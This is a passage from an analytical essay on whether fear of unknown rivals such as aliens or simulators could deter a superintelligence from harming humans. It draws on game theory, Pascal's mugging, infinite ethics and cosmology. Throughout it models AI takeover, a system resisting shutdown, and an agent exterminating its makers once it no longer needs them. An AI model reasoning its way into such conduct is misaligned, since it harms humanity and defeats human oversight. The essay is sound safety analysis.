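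A planner with a cut-off date has a last round, in which it has no reason to cooperate. If its partners know the date and follow the same reasoning, they will not trust it in earlier rounds either.

The result changes when there is always some chance of another round. Each player can then adopt a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other defects and defects for ever afterwards. Let δ be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can stand for a discount factor or for the probability that the game continues, since the mathematics is the same. Against grim trigger, cooperation for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defection earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

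3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the general threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, measured against the benefit of mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, g is 1.

The length of a round matters as much as the superintelligence's patience. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, the weight of the next round falls below 0.5 once rounds are more than 69 years apart. Light travels only 69 light years in that time, so a partner much further away could not be part of such an arrangement.

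The threshold also applies only if the player is certain that the other uses grim trigger. If the player thinks the other is just as likely to defect in every round, the threshold rises to 0.6. If the player gives grim trigger only a 1% chance, δ has to be at least 0.98, which at a discount of 1% a year means the rounds can be no more than about two years apart. An agent facing unknown rivals is likely to have doubts this large.

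In experiments, people usually defect when the theory rules out stable cooperation, but they often defect even when it allows it. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By their seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects cooperated in the first round where the theory ruled out stable cooperation, and 49% did where the theory allowed it.

Axelrod's tournaments are weaker evidence than Hall supposed. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced their result to restrictions on the strategies allowed, which removed the equilibrium where everyone defects. In new simulations that kept the structure of the finite game, other strategies eventually exploited cooperation and drove it out, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

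### Doubt about the other player

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little uncertainty about an opponent can restore cooperation even when both players know which round is last. Suppose one player, Col, thinks there is a small probability q that the other, Row, can only play Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Row is in fact an ordinary calculating player.

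We can follow the proof with the payoffs above by subtracting 1 from each and dividing the result by 2. Mutual defection is then worth 0 a round, mutual cooperation 1, defecting against a cooperator 2, and cooperating against a defector −½.

1. If Row ever departs from Tit for Tat, Col knows that Row is a calculating player. Backward induction then applies, and both get 0 in every remaining round. Row can therefore gain at most 2 by giving itself away.
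2. As long as Col still has the doubt, Col can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for ever. If Col cooperated in the previous round and n rounds remain, this is worth at least qn − ½ to Col on average.
3. If Row plays Tit for Tat, its total stays within a fixed distance of Col's, because it only copies what Col did. So Row can also secure an amount that grows with the number of rounds left.
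4. When enough rounds remain, that amount is greater than the 2 points from betrayal, and Row goes on pretending.

With these payoffs, Row certainly imitates Tit for Tat while more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain. If q is 1%, Row does so until the last 602 rounds, whether the game has a thousand rounds or a billion. The number of rounds in which either player defects has a ceiling that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model with human players and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

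Other kinds of ignorance have a similar effect. Col may know that Row is a calculating player, but if Row is not sure that Col knows, both may keep up the pretence until near the end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. A superintelligence that kept its cut-off date secret could create this kind of doubt.

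This is probably the best support game theory offers for the argument from unknown rivals, since here selfish agents behave well because they don't know whom they are dealing with. But the theorem requires many rounds when the doubt is slight. If q is one in a million, the guarantee applies only when more than six million rounds remain. If a round takes a year and the cut-off date is a thousand years away, q must exceed about 0.6%.

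The kind of doubt also matters. Kreps and colleagues examined a second model, in which a player may enjoy mutual cooperation. Long cooperation is possible but not guaranteed if each side thinks this might be true of the other, but if only one side thinks so, both defect throughout. So it isn't enough for a superintelligence to suspect that a stranger might enjoy cooperating.

An unknown rival usually isn't playing any rounds. Row behaves well because it benefits from each round of Col's cooperation, but a rival that has never made contact provides nothing it could withdraw. A rival playing Tit for Tat would also respond only to how others treated it, so it would not punish harm to humans.

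Defection in the last rounds is a further problem for humans. In the prisoner's dilemma, a betrayed player loses a few points. If a superintelligence cooperated with humans for a million rounds and exterminated them in the final one, its rate of cooperation would still be almost perfect.

### Goals without an end date

Hall could answer that few goals come with a date. Bostrom's machine is meant to calculate decimals of pi with no time limit, and if it doesn't discount, w is 1 however late the response comes. Some ways of valuing an endless future favour restraint even more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes long-run average reward among the standard objectives. A single gain has no effect on an average over infinite time, so any increase in the chance of permanent ruin would stop an agent with this objective from robbing humans once. But if robbing them gave it a small extra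 income for ever, the usual comparison would apply again.

An agent that doesn't discount the future also gives full weight to the distant dangers of restraint, such as the possibility that humans left alive might build a competing superintelligence in ten thousand years. A longer horizon therefore makes restraint more attractive if d is positive and harm more attractive if d is negative. Designers may also have good reason to give a system a task that ends on a certain day, so that it doesn't plan for the next million years.

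Robin Hanson, an economist, suggests in *Long Views Are Coming* that short-sighted agents may not last. He writes that competition has so far rewarded behaviour aimed mostly at the short term, because planning over longer periods is hard. Predators plan a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and organisations can now make modest plans over a few years. But if competition continues long enough, it should arguably favour those who care about the distant future and can plan for it, and eventually they should dominate.

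This is a stronger reason to expect long horizons in old civilisations that have survived much competition than in the first superintelligence on Earth, which would come from a laboratory and might soon have no competitors nearby. Hanson also doubts that a long life produces a long view, since "even immortals can prioritize the short run", and this counts against Hall's argument from unlimited lifetime. He thinks agents with long views may still fight over which direction the future should take. An agent selected for its ability to control the distant future might well decide to start by taking control of Earth.

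Hall himself acknowledged that selection might not favour cooperative machines. He thought that AIs might differ in ability much more than humans do, and that an early lead in the race for resources could remove the pressure to return favours. Goertzel's objection to Waser is similar, and a long planning horizon does not resolve it.

### Threats that might come early

A superintelligence would rarely know when an unknown rival would respond, so it would have to average the weight over the possible dates. Early dates dominate that average. Suppose that, if a response comes, there is a 99% chance that it comes after ten thousand years and a 1% chance that it comes after ten years. At a discount of 1% a year, the later date contributes almost nothing. The earlier date brings the average weight to about 0.009, so restraint is worthwhile if d exceeds roughly one in nine thousand. If the agent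 were certain of the later date, no value of d would make restraint worthwhile.

A short horizon does not defeat the argument from unknown rivals if some rival could act quickly. If the planner is in a simulation, for example, whoever runs it could perhaps act at once. But a short horizon greatly reduces the number of rivals that matter. An infinite universe may contain any number of powerful civilisations, and a planner with a horizon of a century can ignore all those that could not respond within that time, so the size of the universe adds almost nothing to the case for restraint.

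### What a short horizon does to the motive for harm

A short horizon also weakens some of the reasons for doing harm. Suppose a probe takes a thousand years to bring any benefit. An agent that discounts by 1% a year will launch it only if each unit of resources put into it eventually returns more than 23,000 units, and an agent with a cut-off date in fifty years will not launch it whatever the return. Such agents have little reason to conquer the galaxy, or to attack humans because human descendants might one day get in the way.

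Earth's land, energy and raw materials, however, are available now. An agent that wants as much computing power as possible within ten years has a strong reason to take them and to prevent humans from switching it off during that time. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even if it wanted only to win next week's tournament.

The short horizon may even increase the share of its resources that the agent gives up by sparing humans. The figure of one millionth assumed that the agent could obtain vast resources elsewhere. In the Bit Universe, the agent gave up a far larger share of its total by sparing the humans' region when it had few other regions to use. A cut-off date has a similar effect because the agent couldn't benefit from distant regions in time. That leaves mostly the neighbourhood of Earth, and the humans' share of that is much larger than their share of the galaxy.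 So as the horizon shortens, w falls for remote punishments and c may rise.

The effect of a short horizon depends on the system's goal. A system that only has to answer a question by this evening might have nothing to gain from seizing anything, and its short horizon would then make it safer than almost any threat could. A horizon is dangerous when it is too short for distant rivals to matter but long enough for the system to gain from a local takeover.

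### How training sets an AI system's horizon

In reinforcement learning, developers choose the horizon of the reward directly, by ending each episode after a fixed number of steps, discounting later rewards, or both. A common rule of thumb gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies it to the standard factor of 0.99 and gets 100 steps. During training, the agent almost ignores rewards that come much later than that. The example with 1% a year used the same factor, so a threat a thousand years away was ten effective horizons away. In training, however, a step may be one click on a web page rather than a year, and a hundred steps may take a few minutes.

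Rewarding an agent over a longer horizon does not reliably make it plan further ahead. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), researchers trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Longer limits helped on complicated sites that required exploration but made little difference on simpler ones. With 20 steps, the agents interacted for longer but learned more slowly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the reward. If an agent gets a single score after many decisions, it cannot tell from the score which decision earned it, and the effects of an early choice may appear only many turns later.

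Telling a system to care about a shorter period does not necessarily fix poor planning either. *CEO-Bench* (2026) tested language models on managing a simulated company. None of the models ended with more cash than it started with, even when the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days and told the models to maximise their cash over that period.

These findings concern how well systems plan and which rewards shape them, but they don't establish what a trained system would care about. Suppose developers train a system on its profit at the end of each simulated day. It might come to want profit by the end of the day, or profit in general, whenever it arrives. The two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training, because nothing the system does on one simulated day affects the next. They would lead to different behaviour once the system could do something today that paid off, or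 brought punishment, a year later. So a developer who knows the discount factor and the length of every episode still doesn't know how much weight the system would give to a rival that might arrive in a thousand years.

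## Rivals of unlimited power and very small probability

A planner with a cut-off date ignores any threat that would come too late. Suppose instead that a superintelligence gives full weight to the future and counts every threat it can describe, however improbable. The argument from unknown rivals then seems to succeed easily. With w equal to 1, restraint pays when

L > c/d

Suppose restraint means giving up one millionth of everything the agent could gain, and harm raises the probability of the loss by only one in 10³⁰ (a 1 followed by thirty zeros). Restraint is then the better choice only if L is more than 10²⁴ times everything the agent could gain. If L has no limit, then for any d above zero, some threat is large enough to make restraint the better choice.

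So far, the largest possible loss has been 1, meaning everything the machine could have gained alone. If a rival destroys a machine that calculates decimals of pi, the machine loses no more than this, because it can't calculate fewer than zero decimals. But a rival might own far more computers than the machine could ever build, and give them only to a machine that had spared its own makers. By missing this reward, the machine could lose any multiple of what it could have gained alone.

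### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows where this kind of reasoning leads. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times the money. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts that the man has that much. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal sees one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has them and will keep any promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 days on average in exchange for one.

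Bostrom's Pascal has no upper limit to his utility, counts two happy days as exactly twice as good as one, and rejects risk aversion and discounting. The reward is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity don't arise.

Yudkowsky had already named the problem and connected it with AI. In his *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger.

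Yudkowsky explained why the probability of such a threat may not shrink as fast as the number of victims grows. A standard formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, regardless of how much time or memory the program would need. If adding one more arrow to the number of victims took ten more bits, the hypothesis would become about a thousand times less probable, but the number of victims would grow by a factor of far more than a thousand.

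Yudkowsky worried that the behaviour of an AI built on this principle would depend entirely on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. Most people would laugh at the stranger, but the AI would have no instinct to reject the conclusion as absurd. *Pascal's Mugging*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, lists a 2022 question about whether anyone had tried to use the mugging to make an advanced AI behave. That would work only if the hypotheses with the largest stakes happened to favour good behaviour.

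### Rivals who would punish restraint

The mugging descends from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The usual reply, known as the many-gods objection, is that other possible gods would reward other conduct. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven.

Unknown rivals are open to the same objection. A rival might destroy newcomers that leave resources unused, because it admires efficiency or despises weakness. It might regard humans as future competitors and resent an agent that had let them live. It might even punish agents for giving in to imaginary threats. Let p₁ be the probability of a rival that punishes harm with a loss L₁, and p₂ the probability of a rival that punishes restraint with a loss L₂. Fear of rivals favours restraint only if

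p₁ × L₁ > p₂ × L₂

and the difference must also be larger than c. When the two losses are equal, this is the deterrence condition again, with d equal to p₁ − p₂, which may be zero or negative. When losses have no limit, the probabilities hardly matter. A rival that punishes restraint could be a million times less likely than one that punishes harm and still decide the matter by threatening a loss ten million times as large.

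Comparing the expected losses from harm and restraint may not give an answer. Suppose the agent lists possible rivals that punish harm, each ten times less probable than the one before but threatening a loss a hundred times as large. Each adds ten times as much expected loss as the last, so the total grows without limit. A similar list of rivals that punish restraint also has an infinite total. To compare the two, the agent would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which has no defined result.

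The forum post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* draws the opposite conclusion from the mugging. It argues that nobody can prove an outcome with infinite utility is nonsense, so actions leading to it must dominate an AI's behaviour, and any AI will therefore seek power. A critic in the discussion replied that this doesn't follow by logical necessity. The critic is right, since an infinite reward might equally go to agents that gave up power, but the same uncertainty also defeats any attempt to derive restraint from the premise.

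### What could break the symmetry

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing the stranger should make the deaths more likely. Typing QWERTYUIOP might also cause unimaginable suffering somewhere, but it might just as well prevent it, so nobody avoids typing it. Another commenter answered that the stranger has made a threat, and people carry out their threats more often than chance. A third pointed out that the stranger either isn't an ordinary person, in which case evidence about people may not apply, or is telling an outrageous lie for profit. An unknown rival has threatened nobody, so even the second commenter's modest evidence is missing.

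The best argument for a positive d is about motives. A superintelligence that destroys its makers once it no longer needs them has shown what it might do to others, so a rival concerned for its own safety would have reason to act against it, even if the rival cared nothing for humans. It is harder to think of an equally common motive for attacking a superintelligence because it spared its makers. Human societies, the only ones we can examine, generally punish killing and seldom punish people for leaving the harmless alone. If other civilisations also grew out of groups whose members had to live together, they may have similar rules.

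The case has force, though restraint can be dangerous even if no one punishes it, because an agent that leaves resources unused will be weaker if a hostile rival arrives. Suppose that, after allowing for this, the agent still puts d at one in 100,000, and that the rival could destroy everything the agent has. If c is one millionth, restraint is worthwhile, and the argument works without a threat of unlimited size.

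Now add one very strange rival. Its probability is one in 10²⁰, and it offers any machine that destroys its makers 10²⁰ times everything the machine could gain alone. The expected value of this offer is 1, while the expected loss from the ordinary rivals is 0.00001. An agent that counts every possibility would now destroy its makers. **The evidence for restraint concerns rivals with intelligible motives and limited power, so a defender of the argument should want the superintelligence to disregard the unlimited ones.**

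### Reducing the probability of extravagant threats

Baumann (2009), in a reply to Bostrom, pointed out that Pascal fixes the probability before the mugger names the reward, so the mugger can choose whatever number makes the deal look good. A superintelligence would repeat Pascal's mistake if it estimated the probability of "some rival that punishes harm" and then imagined how terrible the punishment could be. It should estimate the probability of each size of punishment separately.

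*Pascal's mugging*, an article on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, describes a proposal in which the probability of a threat is inversely proportional to the number of people it concerns. The mugger then can't win by naming a larger number, because the expected value of his proposal stays the same. But this isn't enough for an agent that considers all possible rivals together. If threats of size ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on each contribute the same expected loss, their sum is still infinite. For the sum to be finite, the probability has to fall faster than the stakes rise.

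Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that would need enormous amounts of computation. He called this a hack and doubted that it was true, because the penalty would also make it more likely that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop. An agent could instead ignore every hypothesis whose probability is below some threshold, but the result would depend on how it grouped its hypotheses. If the threshold were one in a million, and the agent considered a thousand different rivals separately, each with a probability of one in ten million, it would ignore them all. If it treated them as a single possibility, with a combined probability of one in ten thousand, it would take them seriously.

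One can also accept the mugger's reasoning and pay. According to the article on the EA Forum, one reason to do so is that human brains can't represent very large or very small numbers properly, so our feeling that payment is absurd may be unreliable. This is a fair point about human intuition, but a superintelligence that accepted the reasoning would still need to find out which of its many possible muggers to pay.

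### Bounded utility and risk aversion

Bounded utility removes the problem at its source, by giving the value of outcomes a maximum and a minimum. Suppose Pascal values N extra happy days at

1,000,000 × N/(N + 1,000,000)

One day is still worth almost exactly 1, but no number of days is worth more than a million. The mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days are therefore worth just under a million. Multiplying that by the one in 10 quadrillion chance that the offer is genuine gives one ten-billionth of a happy day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. He would accept an offer only if he thought it had at least about one chance in a million of being genuine.

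For a superintelligence, a limit on how bad an outcome can be restores the ordinary comparison. d must exceed c if the worst a rival can do is destroy everything, or a hundredth of c if the scale also includes outcomes a hundred times worse. Remote possibilities still count, but only in proportion to their probability. The agent needs some evidence that restraint is safer than harm.

A bound also affects c in a way that favours the argument from unknown rivals, because extra resources become worth very little to an agent as it approaches its maximum. Suppose an agent values R units of resources at R/(R + 1) and could obtain 1,000 units. If sparing humans would leave it with only 900, its utility would fall from about 0.9990 to 0.9989. It would make this sacrifice to avoid losing everything if d were above about one in 9,000. An agent that valued every unit equally would do so only if d were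 above one in ten.

This is risk aversion in the economist's sense. Each additional unit of resources is worth less to the agent than the one before, so it prefers a guaranteed moderate amount to a gamble with the same average. Such an agent would give up a great deal for a little more safety, but it would do so whatever the source of the danger. If killing humans reduced its risk of ruin by more than one in 9,000, it would accept losing a tenth of its resources in a war against them.

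Risk aversion doesn't solve the mugging if the agent's utility is unbounded. An agent that values resources by their logarithm is averse to risk, but the logarithm has no maximum, so the mugger can succeed by naming a much larger number. The logarithm also falls without limit as resources approach zero, so even an ordinary rival that could leave the agent with nothing would threaten an unlimited loss. The agent would then show restraint if d were even slightly positive and attack if it were even slightly negative.

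### Preparing for the worst case

A very cautious agent might give up probabilities altogether. The worst-case rule, often called maximin, compares the worst outcome of each act and chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. This may look suitable for unknown rivals, since nobody knows how probable they are. Suppose the agent considers three situations:

| Situation | Value of harm | Value of restraint |
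|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 1 | 0.999999 |
| A rival destroys the agent if it harms humans | 0 | 0.999999 |
| Humans, if spared, build a competitor that destroys it | 1 | 0 |

The worst-case rule recommends restraint if the agent considers only the first two situations, and striking first if it considers only the first and third. If it considers all three, both acts have a worst outcome of 0, so the rule favors neither. A related rule, which minimizes the largest regret the agent could have, recommends striking first by a margin of one millionth.

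Under expected utility, evidence can settle the matter, because restraint is better when the second situation is more probable than the third by more than about one in a million. Under the worst-case rule, evidence matters only if it rules out a situation completely. In *AGI is impossible to control*, the machine concludes that it must eliminate unknown threats. The paper in effect applies the worst-case rule to a list that includes the dangers of restraint but omits the dangers of attack. Advocates of restraint who appeal to the worst case tend to include the dangers of attack but omit those of restraint.

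### When the universe already contains infinite value

An infinite universe raises a separate difficulty, even if no rival ever makes a threat. Suppose a superintelligence wants as many paperclips as possible anywhere in existence. An infinite universe with infinitely many civilisations, like the one described in Bostrom's 2024 draft, probably contains infinitely many paperclips already. Turning Earth into paperclips would add a finite number, which would leave the infinite total unchanged.

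Bostrom discussed this problem in *Infinite Ethics*. The Alignment Forum's *Infinities in ethics* gives the example of whales. If the universe contains infinitely many whales, it will still contain infinitely many whether or not we save those on Earth. A theory that ranks acts by total value then ranks all acts with finite effects equally, a result known as infinitarian paralysis. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* about theories such as risk-neutral total utilitarianism, which seem to imply that none of our options is better than any other.

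For the paperclip maker, c and L both lose their meaning, because neither sparing Earth nor being destroyed by a rival lowers the total. The agent has no reason to harm humans or to spare them, so an indifferent superintelligence might do either.

Many agents would escape this difficulty because their goals concern only their own work, but a machine that calculates decimals of pi and could survive for ever faces a version of it. The machine would eventually produce infinitely many decimals with or without Earth's resources, so sparing humans would not reduce its total, while being destroyed would reduce it by an infinite amount. If harming humans gave the machine a 90% chance of surviving for ever and sparing them gave it 91%, the expected total would be infinite either way. The natural way to break the tie is to choose the higher chance, but the machine would then make any finite sacrifice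 to raise that chance slightly. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It would protect humans if d were positive and doom them if d were negative.

The essay *On infinite ethics* points out that fanaticism doesn't solve the general problem, because the hard part is comparing infinite outcomes and gambles between them. The abstract *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists several proposed repairs and puts expansionism first. An expansionist adds up value in a particular order, for example in ever larger spheres around Earth, and compares the running totals. If two worlds differ only in whether Earth keeps its whales, the world with whales is ahead by the same amount in every sphere, so saving them matters again. But the result can depend on the order. In a world with infinitely many good planets and infinitely many bad ones, the total rises without limit if two good planets are counted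 for every bad one, and falls without limit if two bad ones are counted for every good one.

Other repairs have their own problems. Hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers of different sizes, so adding one to an infinite number makes it larger, but constructing them requires arbitrary choices that can determine which of two worlds ranks higher. A bounded domain counts only part of the universe, so it ignores what happens to everyone outside it. Discounting can make the value of an infinite future finite, but it also removes most of the weight of distant punishments. According to *On infinite ethics*, impossibility results show that some otherwise plausible principles must be given up, and the proposed repairs tend either to leave many choices undecided or to conflict with attractive principles.

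A successful repair would make finite local differences matter again. The superintelligence would then compare what it could take from Earth with what a rival might do about it, as it would in a finite universe. Some writers make a different argument, that even rivals with which no contact is possible give an agent reasons to cooperate.

### Hibbard's finite models

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard would avoid these difficulties by keeping infinity out of an AI's design. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. The limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so 10¹²⁴ bits should be enough for the next trillion years. An AI could then use finite sets of utilities and probabilities, with up to 10¹²⁴ bits of precision.

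Hibbard mainly wanted to avoid problems in mathematical logic, but his proposal would also rule out an endless series of ever larger threats, though not all muggings. If utilities were whole numbers of up to 10¹²⁴ bits, Yudkowsky's 3↑↑↑↑3 victims would be far beyond the limit, but Bostrom's 1,000 quadrillion happy days would fit into 60 bits. A finite bound protects an agent from the mugger only if it is low enough, and no bound that low follows from physics. Lloyd's figure also applies only to the observable universe, so it sets no limit for rivals elsewhere or for anyone running our world as a simulation, although Hibbard notes that a designer could choose a much larger finite limit.

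The way Hibbard's agent chooses its model of the world has a stronger effect. The agent considers every program that might explain its observations and keeps only the most probable one, favoring shorter programs as in Yudkowsky's version of Occam's razor. Suppose that describing a world with a hidden rival takes 20 more bits than describing the same world without one, and that both fit the observations equally well. The rival's world is then about a million times less probable, so the agent discards it and treats the rival's probability as zero. The agent therefore ignores Pascal's mugger, but it also ignores rivals that could justify restraint. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a rival could be reason enough for restraint if restraint meant giving up only one ten-millionth of what the agent could gain.

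Hibbard also describes an alternative that adds up the predictions of all the programs. This agent would still take unlikely rivals into account, but it could only approximate the sum, since the number of programs is infinite. It would therefore again have to decide which rivals to fear. The argument from unknown rivals hardly applies to the simpler design.

### Kuipers on trust and unknown unknowns

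All these methods assume that the agent can at least list the possibilities. But Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) that neither humans nor any conceivable computer can reason about the world in its full complexity. Every agent uses a simplified model, which may omit something important that nobody suspects is missing. He calls such omissions unknown unknowns.

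His example is the prisoner's dilemma, with years in jail instead of points. Each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and three years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four years. Prisoners who minimise their own jail time both testify. Kuipers thinks the model is wrong because it leaves out trustworthiness. If staying silent adds 1 to a player's score and testifying subtracts 1, the scores become:

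| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −3 |
| Testify | −1 | −4 |

Silence is now better in both cases. Kuipers acknowledges that this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and says that is his point. In real life, betrayal destroys trust, which returns slowly if at all, and people with bad reputations get fewer offers of cooperation. He therefore describes trust as "non-obvious self-interest". An agent that follows trustworthy rules can do better than one that maximises its payoff using a model too simple to include these effects.

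This gives the argument from unknown rivals a more attractive form when applied to a superintelligence. The agent wouldn't have to name a rival or estimate its power. It would follow rules that preserve trust because its model of the universe is certainly incomplete, and agents that exploit others based on incomplete models often regret it. Hall recommended honesty as a general rule for similar reasons.

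But if the extra point for trustworthiness represents future offers of cooperation, there must be somebody to make them. Kuipers defines a society as a collection of agents that share an environment and interact, and trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to others. A superintelligence that no human can harm isn't vulnerable to humans, and an unknown rival hasn't interacted with it. If the extra point instead represents a value that the designers put into the machine, like Waser's moral emotions, the machine's good behaviour doesn't depend on its ignorance of rivals.

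Kuipers describes a similar failure among humans. In a market, buyers and sellers keep one another's behaviour in check through their choices. A company that dominates its part of the market can escape this pressure and may find it more profitable to manipulate the rules than to improve what it sells. A superintelligence without peers on Earth would be in the same position relative to all of humanity.

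Unknown factors could also favor either sparing humans or acting against them. Among humans, long experience suggests that the factors people overlook usually make betrayal turn out worse for the betrayer than it seemed. Kuipers traces this experience to biological and cultural evolution, in which groups whose members could rely on one another did better than other groups. The first superintelligence would have no record of how superintelligences fare when they spare or destroy weaker beings. Its model might omit a rival that would avenge humans, or a danger that it could have prevented by acting against them sooner. Kuipers's argument gives it a good reason to stay trustworthy towards anyone it expects to deal with as an equal, but that would not include humans.

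## Alien civilisations at astronomical distances

If the universe is infinite, it almost certainly contains civilisations that could overpower any superintelligence built on Earth, but nearly all of them are too far away to do so. The argument from unknown rivals applies only to civilisations that could find out what a superintelligence did to humans and then reach it, and physics limits how many of these there can be.

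### Causal reach in an expanding universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but the gaps between more distant galaxies keep growing, and eventually they grow too fast for light to cross. Light that leaves Earth today will therefore reach only a limited number of galaxies, even if it travels for ever.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that anything leaving Earth now can reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years, of which there are about 20 billion. We can see much further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light from the most distant regions set out when they were far closer to us. We could only ever affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can see.

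The same limit applies in the other direction. A civilisation can affect Earth by what it does from now on only if it is within 16.5 billion light years. A civilisation up to 33 billion light years away can still reach some of the places that a superintelligence from Earth could reach, but beyond that distance neither can ever affect the other. Civilisations that set out billions of years ago have had more time, but even light released at the Big Bang can never travel further than 62.9 billion light years. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* distinguishes the question of whether there are infinitely many galaxies from the question of whether infinitely many are reachable from ours. On the standard model of cosmology, the number within reach is finite.

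A rival that stays at home can punish a superintelligence for its actions only if news of them can reach the rival and a response can get back to Earth. Light can make that round trip only within 8.25 billion light years, half the one-way limit, and Ord counts about 2 billion galaxies within that distance. If the response travels at half the speed of light, the limit falls to 5.5 billion light years and the number of galaxies to about 700 million. A civilisation 12 billion light years away could still attack Earth, but the attack couldn't be a response to anything the superintelligence had done unless the attackers investigated when they arrived.

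Hundreds of millions of galaxies could contain many rivals, but the superintelligence has to estimate how common civilisations are within a finite region. The infinite number of civilisations beyond that region adds nothing to d, the extra probability of loss caused by harming humans.

These figures are based on the assumption that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives almost the same distances and also warns that the conclusions would change if dark energy changed over time. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no such limit.

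### When expanding civilisations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when Earth's descendants might meet aliens. It defines a civilisation as "grabby" if it expands steadily in every direction, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

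Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle of why humans have appeared so early. Many stars will burn for trillions of years, and life is more likely to get through a series of very unlikely steps if it has more time. Most advanced life should therefore appear long after today. They suggest that humans are early because latecomers will find no empty space to appear in.

Their model needs three numbers. The first is how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, which they estimate from the history of life on Earth as the sixth power of time, with a plausible range from the third to the twelfth. The second is how often grabby civilisations arise, which they estimate by treating humanity's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin. The third is how fast these civilisations expand, which they infer from the empty sky. We would see a slow civilisation as a huge patch in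 the sky long before it reached us, but a fast one would arrive soon after it became visible, so seeing none suggests speeds above half the speed of light.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and Earth's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of their scenarios show the spread:

| Scenario | 1% of meetings within | 25% within | 75% within |
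|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, sixth power | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three quarters of the speed of light, twelfth power | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

These dates assume that Earth's descendants also expand, because "meeting" here means contact between two frontiers. If they stayed at home, they would wait longer, since the aliens would have to cross the whole distance.

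The model rests on a single example of advanced life and on the assumption that the date of humanity's appearance is typical. It also excludes civilisations that watch us from hiding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the inference from the empty sky because machines might expand in ways that are very hard to see. Ord describes how a civilisation could do this by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone outside its final territory. A patient civilisation would lose little by waiting, and others would notice it only when it reached their galaxy. So a rival might be much closer than the table suggests.

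Hanson and colleagues give less reason to expect small, quiet civilisations nearby. On their estimates, we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than ten thousand quiet civilisations for every grabby one. To expect one that is active now, we would need a ratio above ten million, even if each lasts a million years.

Most importantly for the argument from unknown rivals, the grabby aliens model assumes nothing about what happens when two grabby civilisations meet. They might fight or keep a peaceful border. We also can't assume that the other civilisation has observed our behaviour. Observers in a galaxy 500 million light years away would now see Earth as it was before the first trees, because the light reaching them left Earth 500 million years ago.

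### What sparing humanity costs

Ord's figures give a rough estimate of c, the cost of restraint, for a superintelligence that wants as many galaxies as possible. Each year it delays setting out puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years would lose it about 0.02% of the total, and a delay of a billion years about 20%.

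If a superintelligence spared humanity, almost all of its loss would come from the delay. The 20 billion galaxies contain at least 10²¹ stars, so leaving humans the entire Solar System would mean giving up at most one part in 10²¹. Thousands of stars go out of reach every second, so a one-second delay would lose more than that.

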